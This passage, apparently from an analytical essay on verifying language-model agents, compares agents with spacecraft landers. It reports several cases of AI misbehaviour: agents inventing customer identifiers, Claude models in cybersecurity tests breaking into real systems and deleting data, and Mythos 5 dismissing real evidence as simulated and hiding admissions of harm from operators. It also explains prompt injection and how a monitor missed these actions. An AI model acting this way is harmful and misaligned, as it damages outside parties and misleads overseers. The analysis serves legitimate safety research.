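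The agent will often be unsure whether a condition holds, for instance whether it has found the right meeting. Armesto and Kolb therefore allow an envelope based on probability, which requires more confidence for more serious actions. This confidence must cover all four matters together. If an agent is 95% sure of each, and its errors are independent, it is only about 81% sure of all four (0.95⁴). That may be enough to hold a fare it can release, but not to buy one.

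Checking actions one at a time is still not enough. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. An agent acting for that employee could draft a payment and then approve it. Each step is permitted on its own, but together they defeat the purpose of approval. The travel limit has a similar gap. If the meeting moves twice and each change adds 150 to the fare, each is within the limit of 200, but the trip costs 300 more.

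To catch these cases, the system needs rules about sequences and a record of what has already happened, such as who drafted each payment or how much the fare has risen since the original booking. The record is easy to keep, but it is harder to think of every combination that should be forbidden. An agent with 20 permitted kinds of action has 190 possible pairs of different actions and 1,140 sets of three, even ignoring their order. Most are harmless, but an engineer has to recognise the ones that are not.

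Armesto and Kolb propose a framework but report no experiments. The framework is useful in practice because it makes unanswered questions visible. If nobody has decided whether the agent may change an international ticket, the field for that decision is empty, and the agent has a reason to ask.

### How well enforcement has worked

The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports two results that seem to conflict. ProbGuard, a monitor tested on simulated household agents, reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. In a study of customer-service agents, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a rule.

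ProbGuard learns from records of earlier runs how likely the agent is to move from one situation to another. It then estimates the chance that the current run will end in a violation and intervenes when that chance is too high, rather than applying fixed rules to single actions. It left about a third of the unsafe behaviour in place. It also needs records from the same kind of work, so it is little help with a task that nobody has tried before.

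The customer-service result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. In this set of simulated airline and retail tasks, an agent talks to a customer, uses the company's tools and has to follow its written policies. Each model was tested in three arrangements. In the first, it called tools directly. In the other two, it also wrote a plan, and a verifier reviewed each proposed action using either general guidelines or the company's policy rules. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, so this was not a test of formal rules. If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the system let the last one through.

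The researchers ran 165 tasks three times in each arrangement, a total of 2,970 runs across the two models. An audit program then checked for violations.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
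| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The table does not support the survey's claim that enforcement reduces safe success, although the survey lists this finding under it. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one never lowered it. The verifier also had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. Its clearest drawback was the extra computing, since it at least doubled the text the models processed and in one setting multiplied it by 2.8.

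Most of the violations occurred because the agents made up identifying details that they should have obtained from the customer. In one retail task, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal information. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the simulated system accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The audit found made-up or untraceable identifiers in 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

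That is hard to reconcile with the other 94% figure, also from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, which is the share of unsafe proposals that the verifier supposedly stopped. Only a third of all runs had no verifier, so more than 90% of the runs with one must also have contained a violation. The verifier and the audit may have counted different things. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text has difficulty determining whether an identifier came from the company's records or from the model. They recommend a programmed check that rejects any identifier the agent has not received from a tool, the kind of rule a closed design would include from the start.

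Dantas and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence on GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. They gave the customer-service finding the lowest rating, Very Low, because it rests on one study in one narrow setting and its headline figures have no confidence intervals. They also rated the evidence on ProbGuard Very Low. Of the nine main claims they assessed across the field, seven received that rating and none reached High. In a later check, they found ten eligible studies that the survey's original search had missed.

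### Does a closed world make an agent less useful?

The customer-service result may mean that closure makes agents less useful, because an agent bound by strict rules often cannot find a permitted way to finish its task. Alternatively, the models may have been too weak and the rules too crude for the study to show much about closure in general.

Sah and colleagues lean towards the first reading and describe agents that could not recover after a rejection, but their figures show a small effect. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong and 18.7% when the verifier had rejected something. The rate fell to 7.7% only when the run also included a technical error, such as a badly formed tool call. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover differently.

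The trials of Soteria are a better test because He and colleagues used stronger models and formal rules. They ran four models on 207 tasks. The airline and retail tasks came from a newer version of the same benchmark, and the rest came from Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks involving files, documents and a command line. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, were as follows.

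| Tasks | Completed, no safeguards | Completed with no violation, no safeguards | Completed with Soteria, all with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the airline and retail tasks, the restricted agent was both safer and more useful, which supports the second reading. Agent-C, an earlier system in the survey, also supports it. When the model is about to make a forbidden tool call, Agent-C steers it to a permitted one. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 84% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66% to 71%.

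Soteria restricts an agent but also gives it a plan, which is part of why the agent completes more tasks safely. With the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini, safe success on the airline tasks was 34% without safeguards. It rose to 44% with an unverified plan, 46% when Soteria verified the plan, 50% when the model could build plans from ready-made parts, and 60% with the runtime monitor. Verifying the plans removed only three of 13 violations. The count reached zero only when the monitor could block calls, because until then the agent could ignore its plan.

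The Toolathlon results support the first reading. Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without safeguards but only eight with Soteria, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from seven to four. Yet the number completed without a violation rose from five to eight for Opus and from two to four for Haiku. Whether the drop in completed tasks counts as a loss depends on whether the broken rules mattered. One of them requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. An agent that writes the file correctly but skips this step breaks the rule without doing harm.

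Soteria's monitor blocks any call that would break a written rule, so its 100% compliance score shows that the monitor worked but does not show whether the rules were complete. People had to check the rules that a language model drafted, because a well-formed rule can still mean the wrong thing. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing their results. A trial on policies that the team had never seen, with the rules frozen beforehand, would be more convincing.

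The evidence favours closure for work that already follows written procedures. He and colleagues needed only a few hours per domain to produce between 24 and 41 rules for such work, and they used the same rules for every task in a domain. They chose 43 Toolathlon tasks from a set of 108, selecting only those that involved files, documents and the command line. Even on these, the best agent completed fewer than one task in five within the rules.

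## Whether the environment and its inputs can be modelled

Soteria's contracts could describe an airline's booking system because programmers had built that system to behave in a documented way. Mars has no such documentation, but engineers can model a landing there because a few equations for gravity, drag and heat apply to every possible descent, including those no spacecraft has made. Even so, two landers crashed when their engineers' models of the descent turned out to be wrong. The four positions first disagree about whether an agent's surroundings have anything comparable to such documentation or equations.

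### Schiaparelli's parachute

The European Space Agency built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a later mission. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the official inquiry into its loss. Engineers could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, so a simulator was their only way to check that the lander would meet its landing requirements. The simulator combined separate models of the atmosphere, the craft's motion, the heat shield, the parachute, the radar and other parts. Engineers ran it many times with slightly different values and used the spread of results to set safety margins, as NASA does. The weakness of this method, according to the report, is that "one mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything".

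Much of the simulation was accurate. The parachute opened at about Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07, and took about a second to fill, as expected. But the parachute model left out the way a canopy swells and shrinks at supersonic speed. The inquiry found that this alone could explain why the lander swung faster than its engineers had expected on 19 October 2016. The software then responded step by step:

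1. The sensor that measured rotation reached the top of its range and raised a flag. Engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted longer.
2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest rate the sensor could report. In fact it was swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, so the craft appeared to be almost upside down.
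3. The radar switched on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted distance to height with the formula height = distance × cos(angle from vertical). The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become a height of about −3.9 km.
4. The software detected that the radar disagreed with its other measurements. After five seconds it used the radar anyway, because it could not land without it, and it kept the wrong orientation.
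5. Since the height was apparently below zero, the software released the parachute and soon shut down the thrusters.

According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander fell from 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

The inquiry concluded that the software had performed as expected. The software even reproduced a sign error from an incomplete requirement, though the error happened to make no difference. The requirements did not state that a height cannot be negative or that a lander cannot drop 3.7 km in one second.

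The parachute's behaviour was already known to science, although the model did not predict it. NASA's more detailed simulation produced many cases beyond the sensor's limit, and its wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights also indicated that this could happen. Tolker-Nielsen also reports that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, and that the other faults would then probably never have been discovered. A safe landing would also have appeared to support the incorrect parachute model.

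### A crater rim on the Moon

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023. The lander kept a running estimate of its altitude and compared it with readings from an altimeter. If a reading differed too much from the estimate, a filter rejected it on the assumption that the altimeter had failed. Ryo Ujiie, the company's technology chief, said at a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the company had deliberately included the filter to protect the lander against faulty sensors.

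On the way to its landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, and the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km. The altimeter measured the change correctly, but the filter rejected its readings from then on. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software estimated that the lander was on the surface when it was still about 5 km up. The lander had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as it should for touchdown, and it kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

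The company had changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the route. As with Schiaparelli, the software detected a disagreement between two measurements. Both teams had decided in advance to treat such a disagreement as a fault in the altimeter, but the altimeter was correct in both cases.

In each case, engineers could identify what the model had left out and add it. Their existing simulators could represent both an inflating parachute and a crater wall. The same physics will apply to the next lander, so each correction permanently improved a compact model that was sometimes wrong.

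### Surroundings without an equation of motion

No equation predicts the next email an agent will receive, because the wording depends on what the sender wants, what the sender has read and perhaps what the agent wrote last time. Websites are also hard to model. Their owners can rearrange pages, change prices and add warnings at any time, so an accurate description of a booking page today may be wrong tomorrow. People's reactions are even harder to predict. If an agent asks a supplier for a discount, the supplier may agree, refuse, ignore the message or raise the price.

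Language models also receive instructions and data in the same form. Livingstone's flow meter could report off, low, nominal or high, and none of those values is a command. In an agent's input, a user's request and a stranger's web page are parts of the same text. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to follow the user rather than a web page, but this is a learned tendency, and no mechanism physically separates the two. Suppose an agent is summarising a supplier's emails and one of them contains the sentence "Send the latest price list to this address." The agent should report the sentence but may obey it instead, a problem security engineers call prompt injection.

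Hostile senders also undermine the statistics that lander teams rely on. Imagine that one email in a million would make an agent do something harmful. Testers who try 30,000 random emails have only about a 3% chance of meeting one:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

An attacker who finds the harmful email can send it to the agent every day. The agent would be fairly safe if emails arrived the way gusts of wind hit a parachute, because gusts are not aimed at the parachute's weakest point.

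Supporters of closure by design do not need to model every input. Their refund agent cannot refund an order twice, whatever anyone writes to it, so nobody has to predict the text. This works when a rule about actions is enough, but in many of the tasks people want to give agents, the right action depends on what a message means or on how somebody outside the system will respond.

### Four tests that reached real systems

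The environment of a cybersecurity test should be easy to model, since engineers build it. In the usual format, called capture the flag, an agent gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models taking such tests had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had checked 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

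According to the instructions, the model had no internet access. But the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and neither company knew. The instructions also put no limits on where the model could look for the secret. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

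| Model | What led it outside the test | How it interpreted what it found | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had the same name as a real company | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a working route to the internet | Treated the internet as simulated | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
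| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Tested the internet and concluded that it was a replica | Broke into one outside system, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had no way to abandon the task | Not yet studied in the same depth | Broke into outside systems |

The testers and the models made the same false assumption about the environment. In July, Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, and said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. If that account were complete, the incidents would resemble the Schiaparelli failure, in which a sound decision-maker acted on bad information.

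The September assessment withdrew much of that account. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It interpreted signs of a real internet as proof of an elaborate simulation, and it took the security companies' scanners that installed its software for scripted actors. The lander's filter had similarly treated a correct reading as a sign of a broken altimeter, but it was following a rule written by ispace's engineers, whereas nobody had written a rule for the model to treat real evidence as simulated.

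Anthropic also reran the model from points in the transcript with the evidence altered. Just before the model committed to publishing the software, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

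Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped on its own in the actual incident, but in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. Correcting the assumption about the environment would therefore have helped in every case. A working barrier would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have fixed how Mythos 5 handled contrary evidence.

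A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this clearer because the testers knew the environment had internet access, which they had deliberately left on. Mythos 5 still went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for treating the people it targeted as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar but less marked results. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not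 the model behaves as expected, which applies the closed-design position to testing.

Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal the problem. None of them included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. The company has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

### Unknown unknowns, context and operating envelopes

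Specialists in robot verification had described this kind of gap in general terms. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) presents the shared view of a working group from industry, universities and government. It leaves aside the verification of AI itself and focuses on systems, physical or software-only, that make their own decisions in complex environments. It excludes factory robots because their owners control everything the robots encounter.

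Leahy and colleagues trace the difficulty to uncertainty and context. By uncertainty they mainly mean the limits of what designers know. Every real environment contains "unknown unknowns", which designers cannot model because nobody anticipated them. These are most common where a system works outside the place it was built for, where the place changes over time, or where the system's own actions change it. ispace's lander met the first condition when its landing site changed. An agent on the public internet routinely meets all three.

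Context covers the legal, ethical and social circumstances of a decision. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a healthcare robot. Working out from observations that a patient needs treatment is a different problem from deciding how to explain the treatment, how far to encourage the patient to take part and whom else to involve. Engineers may need quite different methods to describe the second problem. Opus 4.7 made a mistake about context in this sense. It had the physical facts right, since it correctly identified the company as real, but it was wrong about whether it had permission.

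Leahy and colleagues borrow the *operational design domain* from the car industry to describe the boundary of safe operation. It states the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a self-driving car, these might be daylight, dry weather and certain motorways. The idea suits roads because they are fairly standardised, and the working group wants a version for less orderly places such as people's homes. A language-model agent's domain might be internal mail from colleagues, in English, about orders worth less than 500 euros, with no access to the web.

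Writing such a statement is useful, but somebody also has to notice when it stops being true. The working group distinguishes between a system that has left the conditions it was designed for and one that is still within them but has a wrong model of them, a distinction that applies to the two landers. Existing monitors do not tell these cases apart or select a response. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have become weaker, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid difficult roads or stop altogether. Engineers have to design and verify that fallback separately.

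### Checking decisions against every input

One way to rely less on an environment model is to leave it out of the proof. Dennis, with Michael Fisher and Matt Webster, proposed verifying what an autonomous system decides instead of what happens afterwards. Their method suits layered systems, in which conventional control software handles continuous quantities such as speed and a separate decision-maker chooses between a few options based on yes-or-no facts. At each step a model checker gives the decision-maker every combination of those facts, including combinations that should never occur, as in the cruise-control check that assumed nothing about the driver.

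The decision-maker has to be a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The checker can then test a property such as

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

The proof shows that the agent never intends an action it believes will eventually lead to something bad. It holds in any environment because it includes no claim about what the environment will do.

An agent can pass this kind of check even if its beliefs are false. Schiaparelli's software could have passed, because shutting down the thrusters is the right decision for a lander that has reached the ground. Dennis accepts this limit, since the aim is to ensure that any accident results from inaccurate or incomplete beliefs about the world and never from a choice that the system itself represented as dangerous.

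Developers can apply the method to a language model if the model only interprets the input and a conventional program chooses the action. Suppose the model answers three questions about each message to a shop: does the customer want a refund, is the item damaged, and has the customer sent a photograph? A checker can try all eight combinations of answers at every step and prove that none of them makes the program break a refund rule. This proof covers every message anyone could write, including one designed to mislead the model. It does not show that the model answered the questions correctly, and the program cannot respond to anything the questions leave out.

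When the language model makes the decisions itself, there is nothing for the method to examine. Dennis excluded neural networks because the reasons for their actions are "often quite opaque". Today's models write out their reasoning in what looks like a list of beliefs, but it can be unreliable. In the September assessment, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to a standard question and in 27% when the question promised that its operators would not see the reply. When researchers pointed out that it had just admitted some chance of harm and asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. Checking a property about what the agent believes requires a definite answer about what it believes, but Anthropic's researchers, with full access to the model, sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

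### Detecting that an assumption has failed

Engineers can also keep their assumptions and monitor whether they hold. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same description of the environment for model checking and for monitoring. An engineer writes the assumptions, such as those about the cruise control's driver, in a small purpose-built language. A compiler turns them into a trace expression, a formula that defines which sequences of events may occur. Before deployment, the model checker generates only the sequences that the formula allows. During operation, a monitor checks events against the same formula and reports any that it does not allow.

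The proof applies only while events match the description it used, and the monitor checks whether they do. When the monitor reports a violation, the proof no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Ferrando and colleagues suggest using these reports to correct the assumptions during testing and to trigger a failsafe after deployment. They tried the method on the cruise control from the first section and on a simulation of the Curiosity rover.

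The monitor detects only events that its language can express, so it would miss the sunlight that warms the heated box. It also needs a sensible failsafe. ispace's filter was a simple detector of violated assumptions, and its response to a violation caused the loss of the lander.

For language-model agents, the method works well on assumptions that a program can test without understanding text, such as "This machine has no connection to the internet." During Anthropic's tests, a network monitor could have checked this assumption continuously and stopped each run at the first outside connection, regardless of what the model wrote about simulations. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

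Checking the assumption "no email contains instructions aimed at the agent" requires interpreting the email, and in practice another language model will usually do this. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. A monitor that judges meaning can therefore share the mistake it is supposed to catch, much as two safety layers on a spacecraft can share an error in a rule.

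### What evidence would settle the question

Developers could test directly whether an agent's environment and inputs can be modelled. Before giving the agent a job, they would write down its operational design domain and every assumption about its surroundings, then freeze the list. While the agent worked, they would record whether each harmful surprise broke a listed assumption or was something nobody had thought to list. After each round they would extend the list and start again with new work.

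If the unlisted surprises became rare and stayed rare, the environment could be modelled as Mars can, with corrections that last. If new kinds kept appearing at the same rate, the sceptics would be right about that job. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 tasks in a row without an unlisted harmful surprise would rule out a rate above one in 1,000, but only for similar tasks. The trial would also need people who were trying to cause surprises that the list omits, since random tasks provide little evidence about deliberate attacks. The result could easily differ between sorting a company's invoices and negotiating with its suppliers.

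Simulated trials alone cannot settle whether an agent's environment can be modelled while models distinguish tests from real work. Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag situation in simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. The lower figure may mean that Mythos 5.1 is more careful with real systems, or only that it acts differently in a simulation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that, in a reported 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, an internal sign that the model recognised a test was linked to a choice it made. Anthropic gave little indication of how those choices changed. Running the same tasks with and without suppressing the model's recognition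 of the test would measure that difference and show how far simulator results carry over to the real world.

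## Whether the task can be written as a checkable requirement

An engineer with an accurate model of a database could predict what each command would do to it, but not which rows people want to keep. To verify an agent's work, someone has to specify such preferences precisely enough for a program to check them. Flight engineers usually do this before launch, but people who give tasks to language-model agents usually don't. The four positions differ on whether they could.

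### A flight rule and a request

Direct sunlight can damage a spacecraft's camera. Suppose a flight rule requires the camera to point at least 30 degrees away from the Sun whenever its cover is open. Let *c* be an arrow of length 1 along the camera's line of sight and *s* an arrow of length 1 towards the Sun. Their dot product, c · s, equals the cosine of the angle between them, so the rule becomes

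AG (cover = open → c · s ≤ 0.866)

because the cosine of 30 degrees is about 0.866 and a smaller angle has a larger cosine. At 37 degrees the product is 0.80 and the rule holds. At 26 degrees it is 0.90 and the camera has broken the rule. The software can calculate both arrows from the time and the craft's orientation. The rule is deliberately blunt. A brief exposure at 29 degrees might do no harm, but a fixed limit saves anyone from having to judge.

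Now suppose a manager tells an agent: "Clean up the test database before the release." A colleague on the same team might need nothing more. A program that had to check the result would need answers to at least these questions:

- Which database does the manager mean? A team may have several with "test" in the name, including one that it shows to customers.
- What counts as clutter: fake accounts, duplicate rows, or tables that nobody has opened since spring?
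- What has to stay? Automated tests may rely on some of the fake accounts, and a colleague may be investigating a fault that appears only in the untidy data.
- Should the agent delete rows or archive them, and does a backup exist?
- May it work while other people are running tests?
- If it cannot finish in time, should the release wait?

An engineer could begin with a formula:

AG (delete(r) → (test(r) & !needed(r)))

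The agent may delete a row only if it is test data and nobody needs it. The database may have a column that marks test data, but it has no column for "needed", which depends on what people plan to do next week. Dantas and colleagues define a safety property of a plan as a formula about the agent's actions and the states they pass through. A checker can't evaluate "needed" in such a formula, because neither the actions nor the states include it.

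### The missing condition on Mars Polar Lander

Written requirements for spacecraft can have gaps too. One such gap probably caused NASA to lose Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, according to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, which was its cue to shut down the engines. But the legs unfolded about a minute before landing, and the jolt could trigger a sensor. In tests these false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any that lasted 20 milliseconds or more would produce two positive readings in a row.

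The software recorded the false touchdown and never erased it, but could not act on it until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres. It then checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position, found none because the jolt had long passed, and acted on the old record. The engines would have stopped while the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second, and it would have hit the ground at about 20 metres per second.

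The lander sent no data during the descent, so the board could not confirm this account. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other causes the board considered plausible, including loss of control and a surface the lander was not designed for.

The system-level requirements called for the software to start reading the sensors early, to keep the processor's workload steady, but not to use the data until the lander was 12 metres (later 40) above the surface. Whoever copied these requirements into the software specification left out the altitude limit. Even the original requirement did not mention false signals from the legs, so a programmer could not have learned from it why the limit existed.

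On a literal reading, the faulty program met every requirement that remained. It read the sensors at the right rate, checked for stuck ones at the right time, and stopped the engines only after two positive readings in a row from a working sensor, although those readings were a minute old. A model checker would also have confirmed that the engines never stopped above 40 metres.

The key requirement was that the engines stop only when a leg was on the ground. As with the zoo's turnstile, engineers needed a fact about the world to turn this into a rule about signals. They assumed that two positive readings meant contact, which was false while the legs were unfolding. A leg test had shown the false signals two weeks before the team reviewed the software, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. Technicians later unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running,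 but the sensors had faulty wiring, and the technicians did not repeat the test after correcting it.

The team preparing the next lander found the fault when a test engineer pressed a touchdown button too early and the engines shut down. They fixed it by adding one line of code, and they could write the missing condition in terms they already had, such as sensor readings and altitude. The database rule can't be fixed this way until someone defines "needed".

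### How well models translate requests into formal language

A language model might write the formal requirement. Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main bottleneck in making agents safe. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language were correct.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models translate English into the Planning Domain Definition Language, which many automatic planners accept. A planner needs one file that defines the possible actions and another that gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. The models received the first file and an English description, and had to write the second file.

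The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions listed every fact, such as which block was on which. Others were summaries, such as an instruction to turn each stack of blocks upside down.

Two correct files can look different because they may name the objects differently or leave out goals that follow from the others. Zuo and colleagues therefore wrote a program that turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any goal facts that must be true, and looks for an exact match between the two graphs.

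The lower figure, 24.8%, is for GPT-4o without any examples, and the upper one is for Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task. Many mistakes occurred because the models sorted objects into types, as many published versions of these puzzles do, although the file they were given had no types.

Stronger models have since done better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran newer models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark, giving each model up to three attempts with error reports in between.

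| Model, without examples | Files a planner could solve | Files that described the right problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024, full test set, one attempt) | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The repeated attempts explain little of the improvement, since Opus 4.7 already solved 96.7% of problems on its first try. Under the 3/p rule, 60 correct answers in a row rule out error rates above about 5%.

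The researchers also tried 60 problems that involved durations and quantities, which Chien found hard to express formally for spacecraft. Between 93% and 100% of the files from the two strongest models passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. Some of the files that didn't match may be correct in a different form. Nobody has written a program that can recognise equivalent files for these problems, so the true accuracy is unknown.

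The form of the input also matters. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026), a study of chemical synthesis, found that three leading models' translations always led to a solution when done in stages, but that every model failed every time it had to go straight from chemical notation to planning files.

These benchmarks also leave out most of what makes the database request difficult. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium supplies the description of the possible actions in advance, and Rosa and colleagues add that most of their English inputs were already close to formal language. A description of the blocks contains everything the translator needs, but the manager did not say which fake accounts the automated tests use, so even a perfect translation of the request would lack that information.

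### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

Suppose a model translates the manager's request as "when the agent finishes, no row marked as test data remains." A plan that deletes the entire database meets this requirement, so a checker would approve it with a valid proof. The manager might then skip the backup because the plan had passed verification, in which case the proof would have made the outcome worse.

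Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance and trace it to translations that follow the rules of the formal language but change the meaning. It could have been common with GPT-4o. A planner could solve 94.4% of the files GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% of the files described the right problem, so about three in four of the solvable files would have produced valid plans for the wrong problem.

With better models, the error is rarer but also harder to notice. All 59 of GPT-5.5's files passed every automatic check, including a review by a second language model, but four of them described the wrong problem.

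Rosa and colleagues also compared a critic's verdicts with human judgement on 24 files. The two agreed on 13, about what random guessing would produce. The critic accepted three files that misrepresented the task and rejected eight that were faithful. The main experiments used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the critic, so a stronger model might do better.

Engineers could also ask two models for separate translations and compare the translations with a program like the one in *Planetarium*, which takes about 12 milliseconds per problem. A difference would show that at least one translation was wrong, but matching translations could still both be wrong, because models can make the same mistake, as they did with the types.

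A more direct approach is to show people what a requirement permits. A planner that looked for the shortest plan satisfying the mistranslated database rule would probably return "delete all the tables". The manager could see that this plan is wrong without any training in logic. This approach works best on large mistakes, because a plan that deletes only one colleague's 40 rows would look reasonable to a manager who did not know about those rows.

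### Proofs that a machine can check

Some agent tasks have none of these difficulties. Christopher Sogg's 1991 local smoothing conjecture says roughly that waves can focus very sharply but only for a short time. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026. A version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, existed by the next day. The result also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

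In a Lean proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The result does not depend on how the proof was found, so a language model could have guessed it or tried a million dead ends first, and nobody had to understand the model's weights or limit what it could write.

This is a serious objection to the view that nobody can have strong confidence in a trained model's work. However, the confidence is in the proof, not the model. Nobody could have guaranteed on 17 October that the model would find a proof.

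Proving a formal statement in Lean is a closed task because mathematicians had settled what would count as success long before the model started. Every term in the statement is defined in Lean, so whether a proof is correct does not depend on a sensor, a website or a colleague's plans. A failed proof also does no damage, so the agent can try again, which may not be possible after an agent deletes the wrong database table.

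People still have to read the formal statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examined an earlier set of proofs from OpenAI. Some of the checks were mechanical, such as searching for unproved steps or extra assumptions, but no kernel can confirm that a formal statement means the same as the conjecture it is meant to express. A mistake in the statement produces "a theorem that is true and off target". For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and someone who forgets this can prove a different statement from the one they intended.

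Lean's check also covers only the formal statement it was given. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also include the claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, which the check of a single example does not cover.

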